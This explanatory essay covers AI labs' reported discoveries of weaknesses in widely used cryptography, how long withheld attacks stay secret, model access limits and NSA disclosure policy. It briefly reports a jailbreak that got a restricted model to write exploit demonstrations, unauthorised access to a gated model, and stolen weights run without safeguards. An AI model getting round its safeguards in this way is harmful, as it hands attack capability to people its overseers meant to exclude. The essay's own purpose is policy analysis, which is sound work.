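Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a December 5 statement that the NSA's warning referred to their discoveries. The statement is the fullest account from the people who did the work. The weaknesses have always existed and lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are design weaknesses rather than software bugs. The companies reported them promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to keep both their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

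They defended looking for such weaknesses. Testing a model before its release shows what it can do, and an early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also noted that labs in other countries are doing research.

| Subject | Confirmed by December 7 | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Finders | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately, while testing unreleased models | Whether both found the same weaknesses |
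| Time of discovery | "In recent months" | Exact dates of the discoveries and reports |
| Affected algorithms | Some that are in use today | Their names |
| Unaffected algorithms | NIST's post-quantum standards | Whether any others are safe |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | How much work an attack would need |
| People informed | The US government, the UK centre and Cloudflare | Who else, and how much each was told |

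The companies can expect to keep the weaknesses secret for less time if both found the same ones, because that would mean two groups reached the same result within months of each other.

*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic's research on cryptography had been on hold since October. If that is right, the US government probably knew about at least part of the problem for a month or more before it warned the public. But the report does not establish that a particular discovery caused the pause, and neither company has given a date.

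### The search for the missing name

People learned from the official texts that some widely used cryptography was weaker than they had thought, but not which cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a "messy and confusing" process that left an information vacuum. Online speculation grew worse through the week. Some people came to fear that banks and large parts of the internet would be open to attack within days or weeks, although no official or company had described such a threat.

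Outsiders tried to work out the target. At least one experienced developer studied the NSA's guidance for clues, and a well-known security writer repeated what a source had told him. Soghoian collected several such guesses, all of which remain unconfirmed, and warned that the hints behind them might not be accurate. A correct guess ends the secrecy without giving defenders the extra time a planned announcement would have allowed, and a wrong one may lead operators to spend their first year on the wrong systems.

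People who had been briefed, or who might have been, added to the speculation. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, posted on Wednesday: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." He added that his company could not give all the details yet. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) carried the post alongside experts who said the announcements did not mean current encryption was broken. Prince presumably wanted his readers to act, and a personal message may well have moved some who ignore government notices. But readers have no way to decide between an insider who stresses how serious the matter is and a former NSA official who says it isn't an emergency. A lab that briefs outsiders could ask them all to use one agreed description of the danger.

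Experts without inside knowledge mostly gave sensible advice. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that ordinary people didn't have to do anything, because they don't design the systems. He was also surprised, and called such a warning from the NSA quite rare.

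Not knowing which algorithm is weak makes it harder for operators to decide what to fix first. Suppose a company has 200 systems that use older cryptography, 50 of which use the weak algorithm, and it can replace the cryptography in 40 systems a year. If it knew which algorithm was weak, it could fix those 50 systems in 15 months. If it worked in random order, it would have fixed only about 12 or 13 of the 50 by then, and it probably wouldn't reach the last one until near the end of the fifth year.

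Instead of choosing at random, a well-run company could start with data that must stay secret for many years and with equipment that it can't update later, as the NSA advises. That order makes sense whichever algorithm is weak, so not knowing the algorithm's name matters less to such a company than the example suggests. It matters more where an operator has no inventory, or where two equally important systems use different algorithms and the budget covers only one.

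### The case for naming no algorithm

Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argued for a similar approach while the rumours were still spreading. According to Tangermann, Yu told Nature that a company with a practical attack should announce that it exists, keep the details secret, and give the world time to migrate. Nobody has said that the attacks found by Anthropic and OpenAI are practical, but Yu's reasoning also applies to weaknesses that could become practical.

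Operators normally need to know which algorithm is weak before they can replace it. The government could leave the name out because a migration from several older algorithms to published standards was already under way, so it only had to tell operators to finish sooner. Those who follow that advice will eventually remove the weak algorithm without learning which one it was. This would not work for an algorithm outside the migration, because operators would have no reason to replace it.

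Withholding the name also makes an attacker's search harder, though probably not by much. If there are five plausible targets, a team with the resources to study only one has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one, which may be enough to discourage a criminal group. A large intelligence service can study all five, and it now knows that the search is worthwhile.

Early signs suggest that some large organisations moved faster because of the warning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare brought their migrations forward, and NIST promised an earlier timetable, but most of these organisations knew more than the public did. There are no figures yet on whether hospitals, utilities or small banks have changed their plans in response to the warning, which did not specify an algorithm.

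### The criticism

Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, thinks the secrecy is creating risks of its own. He fears a rushed version of the Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing that went into them. He points to a recent outage at the US aviation regulator as an example of what can go wrong when people change networks. This is still a prediction, since none of the week's reports describes a failure caused by a panicked migration.

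His argument about who gets told is more convincing. Cloudflare has been briefed and can start with the systems that matter most, while a hospital that has not been briefed must guess which those are. The German agency announced a review of rumours two days before the American warning, and it isn't public whether anyone had told the agency about the real findings. Governments and companies that have not been briefed depend on the same cryptography as those that have.

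Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that anyone who speaks publicly risks losing access to the most important event in their field. Academic cryptographers have been largely silent about the unpublished findings. As a result, much of the technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it breaks codes as well as making them. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and he wants NIST to speak for the government on the subject.

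CIRG, the 21-member group that reviewed the lattice papers, could examine the withheld findings and publish only its judgement of how urgently people should act. This could meet much of the criticism while keeping the findings secret, which complete freedom to speak would not. CERT/CC uses, for illustration, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a leak per person, and at that rate briefing 21 more people would add a risk of about 2 percent. That risk seems reasonable for a judgement that operators, particularly those outside the United States, would find easier to trust.

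The companies could also have told people when to expect more, as in FIRST's middle course between secrecy and full disclosure. Even if they don't know when it will be safe to publish the method, they could promise a progress report in, say, three months. People would then have less reason to treat every hint before then as news.

NIST's new timetable may give operators the priorities they lack, but it will be hard to write without revealing where the weaknesses are. If NIST sets an earlier date for one algorithm than for others, attackers will take that as a sign of weakness, even if NIST has an unrelated reason. If it moves every date forward by the same amount, it reveals nothing, but operators will still not know where to begin. NIST could avoid both problems by setting dates according to how a system is used, with the earliest for long-lived secrets and for devices that nobody can update.

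## How long a withheld attack stays secret

Anthropic and OpenAI can choose when to publish their methods, but not how long everyone else will go without them. Another group may find the same weakness (rediscovery), someone who knows the method may leak it, or an intruder may steal it. The time until the first of these happens is Z in Mosca's inequality, so it determines how much of a migration can finish while the attack is still secret. A lab can limit leaks by telling few people and make theft harder by securing its computers. It has much less influence over rediscovery, which depends on what other people study and how good their tools are.

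### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose n groups can find an attack, and each finds it at a constant rate of r per year. A rate of 0.02 means a group would need 50 years on average. The chance that a given group has not found the attack after t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. If the groups work independently, the chance that none of them has found it is e^(−rt) raised to the power n, or e^(−nrt). The chance that at least one has found it is therefore 1 − e^(−nrt).

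Nobody knows the true values of n and r for a withheld attack, so the table uses three invented cases.

| Groups searching | Average time each would need | Found after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 years | 5% | 14% | 22% | 36% |
| 10 | 50 years | 18% | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| 20 | 20 years | 63% | 95% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Public websites took about three years to leave SHA-1 after Microsoft set a deadline, and NIST will disallow RSA and elliptic curves at the end of 2035, nine years from now. If ten groups would each need 50 years on average to find a withheld attack, it has a little better than even odds of staying secret for three years and about one chance in six of staying secret for nine.

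If ten groups are searching, the risk that one of them finds the attack stays below 10 percent until 2035 only if each group would take more than 850 years on average to find it. That is hard to believe of a weakness the lab's own model has just found.

The formula gives the chance that somebody else has found the attack, which may happen long before the public hears of it. The makers of Flame used their own variant of the MD5 attack in secret until investigators discovered the malware. A lab that sees no sign of rediscovery therefore can't conclude that none has happened.

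### Two estimates for software flaws

Spy agencies that keep software flaws for their own use face the same question, and two studies from 2017 tried to answer it with data. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers had not known about. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws have a second discoverer within a year.

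The difference between the two estimates is large over a migration that takes years. If the annual rate stays constant, RAND's figure implies a 16 percent chance of rediscovery within three years and 41 percent within nine. The figures from Herr and colleagues imply 39 to 49 percent within three years and 77 to 87 percent within nine.

Much of the disagreement is probably because the researchers had access to different kinds of flaw. RAND's exploits came from a private group that had reason to keep flaws others were unlikely to find. The flaws in *Taking Stock* came from software makers' records, so someone had already found and reported every one. Browser makers pay for such reports, and many people who search for flaws run similar automated tools on the same code.

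Another difference is that RAND counted flaws that became public, while Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of the same flaw. RAND's own data also give different rates depending on the measure. The exploits survived for 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate would mean losing about 13.5 percent a year, not far below the lower figure from Herr and colleagues. None of these estimates includes people who found a flaw and told nobody, so all may be too low.

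They are also a loose guide to cryptography. Far fewer people can search for a design weakness than for a bug, which should make rediscovery slower. But a design weakness stays in place until users abandon the algorithm, whereas programmers sometimes remove a bug by accident when they rewrite old code.

### What intelligence agencies managed to keep secret

The best known example of a withheld attack is differential cryptanalysis, which stayed secret for sixteen years. It is a general method of attacking ciphers by studying how differences between inputs affect the output. In the early 1970s, an IBM team designed the cipher that became DES. Coppersmith (1994), a member of that team, recounts in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the designers knew about the method by 1974 and made DES resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method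 secret because it worked against many other ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, rediscovered the method and presented it in 1990.

Secrecy was easier in those years because few academics worked on ciphers, and they had little computing power. The secrecy also did little harm to DES users, since the cipher's designers had already protected it against the attack. Designers elsewhere did not know about the attack, and FEAL, a cipher that Japanese engineers published in 1987, proved very weak against differential cryptanalysis.

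Other discoveries stayed secret for less time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the method that Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman published as RSA four years later. In 1995 the NSA corrected a weakness in the original SHA without explaining it. The weakness presumably stayed secret only until Wang's attack of 1997, and people could already infer from the correction that there was something to find.

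Together, these cases amount to three rediscoveries in 22 years of secrecy, or about 0.14 a year. At that rate, a secret has roughly an even chance of lasting five years. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the list leaves out any secret that an agency still holds, which makes the rate look higher than it was. But people did this work without AI in all three cases, so the rate may be higher now.

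### Two labs in the same month

AI labs have recently matched each other's results much faster. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that gives a list of conditions, each involving three on-off switches, and asks whether any setting of the switches satisfies them all. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the hardest of these puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches. More than 800 papers assumed this or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

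The exponential time hypothesis stood for 27 years before two companies refuted it at the same time. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on October 16 with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, compared with a billion for the AES attack. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm on the same day, and that the two papers give the same formula for the running time. Both companies announced their results on Monday, October 26 (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). If Anthropic had decided on October 16 to keep its algorithm secret, OpenAI would still have had an equally fast one that day.

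The refutation is not an attack on any cipher, and it may overstate how often labs duplicate each other's work, because the hypothesis was famous and several labs were likely to try it. Nobody has reported that a second lab found the HAWK attack before Anthropic published it. The weaknesses that the two companies reported to the government are more relevant, though it isn't public whether both found the same ones.

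A lab that learns another lab has found the same attack should immediately shorten its estimate of how long the attack will stay secret, even if the other lab is equally careful with it. Suppose the first lab considers it equally likely that the attack is easy or hard for others to find. Other groups together would find an easy attack at a rate of 0.4 a year and a hard one at a rate of 0.02. The lab then learns that another lab found the attack within three months. An easy attack had a 9.5 percent chance of being found that quickly, and a hard one only 0.5 percent, so the odds are now about 19 to 1 that the attack is easy. At the rate for an easy attack, there is an even chance that yet another group will find it within 21 months.

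### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that groups search independently, but AI labs read the same papers, train their models on much of the same text, and hire each other's staff. Their models also tend to reach a given level of ability at about the same time. Discoveries will therefore cluster, and an attack that no lab could find for years may come within reach of several labs within a few months of each other.

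Published work can also make a second discovery more likely. The Hacker News reports that the HAWK attack built on a paper by van Gent and Pulles, who did not think at the time that their work affected HAWK. Anyone else who read the paper could have started from the same work. An attack one step beyond the literature is much more likely to be found again than one that required a new field of mathematics, and the lab that found it is well placed to judge which kind it has.

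The assumption of a constant rate is even less realistic. HAWK survived two years of expert review before a model broke it in 60 hours. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* quotes Anthropic as saying that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A rate estimated from the period before such a change does not apply after it.

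A rising rate changes the safest row of the table most. Five groups that would each need 100 years have a combined rate of 0.05 a year. If that rate doubles every year, the chance that somebody has found the attack after t years becomes 1 − e^(−0.05(2^t − 1)/0.693). It is 7 percent after one year, hardly more than the 5 percent in the table. After three years it is 40 percent instead of 14, and after five years 89 percent instead of 22. A lab that saw no sign of rediscovery in the first year could feel reassured just as the risk was starting to grow quickly.

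The number of capable groups can also rise suddenly. Five models tested on CryptanalysisBench, the public set of 191 tasks released in July, each broke between 65 and 86 percent of the easier ciphers, The Hacker News reports. Each also broke between six and twelve full-strength designs in the harder part. These targets were much weaker than the algorithms that protect the internet, but the results suggest that several models are close in this skill. Once a company sells access to a strong enough model, any customer with about $100,000 could in principle become one of the n groups.

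### Knowing that an attack exists

People search harder for something when they know it is there. The details of the 2008 DNS flaw stayed secret for almost four months before vendors announced that the flaw existed, but for only 13 days afterwards. The announcement of the ROCA vulnerability was enough for two cryptographers to reconstruct an attack.

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical problems with a reward of $1 million each. That was enough for them to set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," explained Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. About 10,000 copies of the model worked at the same time for some 88 hours (both figures are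 from The Next Web), equivalent to about a hundred years of continuous work by a single copy. They produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, at a cost of millions of dollars.

The rumour made a very expensive attempt seem worthwhile by showing that current models could solve problems of this kind. It did not need to include a method. The US government's December 2 warning probably had a similar effect on cryptography, even though it did not name an algorithm.

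A rough calculation shows how much that is worth to a searcher. Suppose a team sees a 5 percent chance that an algorithm has a weakness within reach of its model, and a $100,000 run would find such a weakness one time in five. The first run then has a 1 percent chance of success, or an expected cost of $10 million per success. If a credible lab announces that this algorithm is weak, the chance rises to 20 percent and the cost falls to $500,000. If the lab says only that one of five algorithms is weak, a run against any one of them has a 4 percent chance, at $2.5 million per success. Withholding the name preserves part of the protection, but the search still costs only a quarter of what it would with no announcement.

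People who have read that a weakness exists will also keep searching when a model's first answer is that the search is hopeless, as Claude Mythos Preview's was for AES.

Warnings are still worthwhile, because operators need a reason to hurry a migration. But a lab should assume a higher rate of rediscovery from the day it gives the warning. Before then, it should prepare as much as possible, including the standards, the software and the briefings for large operators.

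### Leaks and theft

Leaks and theft add to the risk from rediscovery. If all three happen at constant rates, the total rate is their sum. In the earlier example based on CERT/CC's figure, each party that knew a secret had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in any 90 days, or a rate of about 0.004 a year. The total here also includes rediscovery at 0.2 a year, as in the middle row of the table, and theft at 0.05 a year, which is an invented figure.

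| Parties who know the method | Leaks per year | Total rate | Chance the secret lasts 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 4% |

With ten parties, rediscovery makes up more than two-thirds of the total risk, so cutting the list to five would hardly help. Leaks are the largest risk when the list has a hundred parties.

A withheld attack could also leak through the AI tools that researchers use. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on problems close to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Axios reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. OpenAI said that it had not looked at the two researchers' data, and Altman said the approaches appeared to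 be different. The company called it unlikely that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. Even an unlikely leak is worth preventing when an attack is being withheld, so anyone who knows the method should keep it out of other companies' AI tools.

A thief could steal either the description of an attack or the model that found it. The model may be more useful to the thief, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, are enough to run a copy elsewhere without the company's safeguards. The thief could then repeat the search for a withheld attack and look for others. The access limits and tighter security that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December address both kinds of theft.

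### Restricting the models

Labs also try to slow rediscovery by controlling who can use their strongest models, and for what. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Such a head start works best for software bugs, which the partners can repair within weeks. It helps less with a design weakness, because the partners can only begin a long migration.

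Anthropic later offered its strongest model as two products (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals who verify their identity. In December, both companies promised safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. These will cover internal models too, which should also reduce the number of employees who could come across such an attack.

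Each of these barriers has gaps. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos despite the limits on Project Glasswing. In June, Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable write working demonstrations of software flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use the same ability to understand and fix those flaws. Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said that Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. If so, some users blocked by a stricter Fable would have got the same help from another company's model.

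Cryptography is probably harder to filter than hacking. A request to break into a named company's server looks suspicious, but much of cryptanalysis is ordinary algebra and statistics. A filter that caught all of it would refuse many students and mathematicians who have no interest in codes. The safeguards can still stop people who ask openly for an attack on a standard algorithm, and anyone else seeking one must understand the subject well enough to disguise the question. The safeguards therefore protect better against untrained criminals than against an intelligence agency.

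### How far behind open-weight models are

Companies can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, run the models on their own machines, retrain them to remove refusals, and use them unmonitored. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed models vary. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, put the gap at roughly a year in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024). In October 2025, using a broader index of abilities, it found an average gap of about three months. The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers and are still some months behind.

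The gap is somewhat longer for a withheld attack, because the labs found the weaknesses with models they had not released. If a company releases such a model six months after the discovery, and open-weight models match it three to twelve months later, people without access to a leading lab will have a comparable tool 9 to 18 months after the discovery. The web took three years to leave SHA-1, twice the upper figure, even though browser makers enforced the deadline. Restrictions on commercial models could therefore protect only the first part of such a migration.

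Even a comparable open-weight model might not find the attack soon. General benchmarks are a poor measure of skill in cryptanalysis, and a long search takes money and persistence. But because attackers want something practical, they can test each idea and keep the one that works, which spares them the long checking that the AES attack needed.

Labs are also trying to stop others from using distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to close the gap. aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster* cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share intelligence about Chinese labs distilling their models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had previously dealt with safety research and policy. Stopping distillation would lengthen the gap, but it wouldn't slow the research that Chinese labs do themselves.

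To help estimate the effect of new models, a lab can give each new public or open-weight model the same task, without hints, on secure machines, and see whether it finds the attack. A success would clearly show that the attack is unlikely to stay secret for long. Failures are weaker evidence. If a model fails in 100 independent runs, the lab can be 95 percent confident only that each run has less than a 3 percent chance of success. If outsiders made 50 similar runs a year, a success rate just under 3 percent would still produce one or two rediscoveries a year. The lab's 100 runs would cost $10 million if each cost as much as the HAWK search. The tests are worth running mainly for early warning, and a lab should not treat failures as a reason to wait.

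### What restrictions cost

People who test algorithms for a living need the same abilities as attackers. NIST is still choosing new signature schemes, and outside cryptographers are supposed to attack the candidates before anyone depends on them. If public models refuse to help, most of this work will fall to the few companies that own unrestricted models and to the researchers they approve. An academic in a country where these companies vet few people may have to use a weaker open-weight model, and might miss a flaw that a better model would have found.

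Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports caution about publishing attacks but not about looking for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open research and hostile testing, and that nobody can count on keeping mathematical discoveries within one country or a handful of labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But the history of differential cryptanalysis supports her claim about secrecy, because two researchers in Israel discovered the technique while an American company and the NSA were keeping it secret.

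Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their December statement. Johnson reads part of that statement as a reply to people who want to restrict American companies' research on cryptography. The companies point out that other countries have labs too. This is a fair argument against a ban that would bind only American labs, but it also applies to the companies' own safeguards, because a refusal by Claude or ChatGPT doesn't bind a foreign developer. Such refusals also stop some honest cryptographers.

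The safeguards are easier to defend than a ban because they can have exceptions. A company can refuse anonymous customers but give a known cryptographer full access and log how they use it. Anthropic already does something similar for cybersecurity and biomedical organisations. The company could allow work on algorithms that nobody uses yet by default, since finding an attack on one harms no one. The strictest rules make sense for widely used algorithms, where a single success by the wrong person could expose millions. Even there, the rules mostly slow attackers who depend on American companies for their tools, and the most capable attackers don't depend on them.

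## What governments may ask of labs

A lab that finds a weakness in a widely used algorithm has good reason to tell a government, which can warn military networks, brief allies and set dates for replacing the algorithm. Officials may then ask the lab to keep the weakness secret or to stop looking for others. According to press reports from December 2026, three American labs have paused such research at the NSA's request, and the agency has proposed rules for anyone who continues it. The NSA is an awkward choice for this role because it also breaks codes.

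### An agency with two jobs

The NSA protects the US government's classified networks and intercepts foreign communications. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian telling Reuters that people never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". When each army built its own cipher machines, the agency could break a foreign machine without putting American ones at risk. Now American hospitals and foreign spies use the same algorithms. If the agency warns everyone about a weakness, its targets will fix it too. If it says nothing, it can keep reading their messages, but so can any other country that finds the weakness.

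The NSA has used its influence over standards both to strengthen cryptography and to weaken it. Its unexplained correction of SHA in 1995 made the algorithm stronger. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 exposed a secret effort to undermine cryptography, which included influencing Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating keys. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that NIST withdrew the algorithm and that the affair damaged confidence in the government's role in setting standards. The NSA did not give its real reasons in either case, so outsiders had to work out for themselves which change had helped them.

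Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they reported have always existed, so the NSA may have already found them. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can know whether it had. If it had, it learned from the labs' reports that it was about to lose a private advantage.

Some governments separate cyber defence from spying. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security does not spy abroad, while the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, which spies abroad. The public can more easily trust advice from an agency that doesn't spy. But the government still has to choose between fixing a weakness and using it, and a purely defensive agency may have fewer codebreakers to judge a lab's claim that it has found an attack.

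### How the US government decides what to disclose

The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* (MDL, 2017) quotes a White House fact sheet, according to which the process determines whether the government will tell a company about a flaw in its product or keep the flaw for operations and intelligence. The process dates from the Obama administration, but the public first saw how it worked in November 2017, when the Trump administration released the charter, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The charter gives priority to disclosure unless the government has a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw (United States Government, 2017).

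Ten bodies sit on the review board: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. It also runs the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*.

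An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it with a recommendation. The secretariat passes it on within one business day, and the other agencies then have five business days to object. If they disagree, they have another seven business days to negotiate before the board decides, by a vote if necessary. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and police work against how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether anyone can fix it. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the board withholds a flaw, it reconsiders the decision every year.

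Rob Joyce, who then oversaw the process at the White House, defended keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors" whom the government might not otherwise detect, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). The board also has options between full disclosure and silence, such as telling allies in secret, or telling people how to protect themselves but not what the flaw is. The December warning took the second approach, although officials haven't said whether the labs' findings went through the process.

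Under the charter, an agency doesn't have to put a flaw through the normal review if a partner agreement or a sensitive operation restricts what the agency may share. It reports such flaws only to the board's chair. A lab that hands over a finding under a confidentiality agreement could therefore keep it from the agencies most likely to argue for disclosure. The lab would be safer stating in its report that the government may pass the finding to whoever can help replace the algorithm.

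Under the other provision, an agency that learns of a weakness in a cryptographic function the NSA has approved must tell the NSA, which takes charge of the case and submits it. The agency with the greatest interest in using the weakness therefore describes it to everyone else. Soghoian considers the whole process tilted towards secrecy. At least half the members do have intelligence or law enforcement branches, though the same departments also run networks they need to protect.

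The process works best for flaws that only the government knows about. When a lab discovers a flaw, the board can decide what officials do with it, but it can't keep the flaw secret without the lab's cooperation. That gives the NSA a reason to want rules for the labs themselves.

### Two Windows flaws

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers through a flaw in their file sharing. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that somebody had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. On May 12, the ransomware WannaCry began using it to spread, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, which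 cancelled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

The White House released the charter in response to technology experts, who had demanded more openness because of the Shadow Brokers' leaks, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). Henderson (2017) reported in *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* that officials had spent the previous few months reviewing the process.

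The NSA could warn Microsoft only because it noticed the theft. Microsoft released a patch 59 days before WannaCry, but many victims hadn't installed it. Defenders of the NSA's choice can cite that patch and the years of intelligence the agency gained. But 59 days is enough only for a flaw that a patch can fix. If the stolen tool had attacked the mathematics of an algorithm, Microsoft could only have advised its customers in March to begin a migration.

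In January 2020 the NSA disclosed a flaw in how Windows 10 checked certain certificates. An attacker could have used it to pass off malware as a trusted company's software or to impersonate a secure website. The makers of Flame had worked hard to gain a similar ability, so the flaw would have been valuable to a spy agency. The NSA told Microsoft, which released a patch on January 14 and publicly credited the agency for the first time. CISA gave federal agencies ten business days to install the patch. Outside researchers published working demonstrations of the attack within about two days, so even this well-managed disclosure left organisations that were slow to patch exposed.

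That flaw was an implementation bug. Elliptic curves themselves were sound, and Microsoft only had to correct one check in its code. So neither case shows what the NSA would do with a design weakness. The nearest precedent is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM, after discussions with the agency, kept secret until outsiders rediscovered it.

Two cases also do not show how often the NSA withholds flaws. The agency said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is hard to interpret, because the flaws it kept were presumably among the most useful, and it may have used some of the others before disclosing them.

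### Earlier attempts to control research

American officials have tried several times to limit what private researchers publish about cryptography. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, shortly before a conference at Cornell University. He warned that publishing or presenting work on cryptography could break arms export laws. Reporters found that Meyer worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own.

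The letter still had an effect. At MIT, Rivest and his colleagues delayed sending out copies of their RSA paper for several months while the university took legal advice. Martin Hellman of Stanford, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, presented two papers at Cornell in place of his students Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, who had more to lose from a prosecution. Nobody was charged, and in 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

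That spring the government used another law, which lets it keep patent applications secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied for one on a cheap voice scrambler. The government issued orders on both applications that made it a crime to discuss the inventions. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. Nicolai's lasted until the autumn.

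The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, asked for talks, and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee would consider disagreements, and authors remained free to publish. Davida, a group member, dissented. Many researchers took part for a time, and the NSA seldom objected. The arrangement had no formal end, but it became less important as cryptography spread to companies and to countries outside the agreement.

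By 1989, an objection from the NSA could achieve little. That year the agency opposed publication of a paper on fast encryption by Merkle, who was then at Xerox. Someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online.

In the 1990s the government returned to compulsion by requiring licences to export strong encryption software. Daniel J. Bernstein, who later helped reconstruct the ROCA attack, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had written as a student. A trial court and an appeals panel ruled for him on free-speech grounds. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, before the courts settled the matter.

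Compulsion failed each time, partly because its targets wanted to publish and could find lawyers, reporters or foreign colleagues to help them. The voluntary 1981 agreement lasted longer and did less harm. A similar agreement may suit AI labs better than the original suited universities, because a few companies now have the strongest models and already want to keep dangerous results secret. But the 1981 agreement covered only publication, not the research itself.

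### The pause and the proposed rules

A Reuters report of December 6, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), attributes the news of the proposed rules to two unnamed people. The NSA has shown AI companies proposals with three main parts:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
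- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

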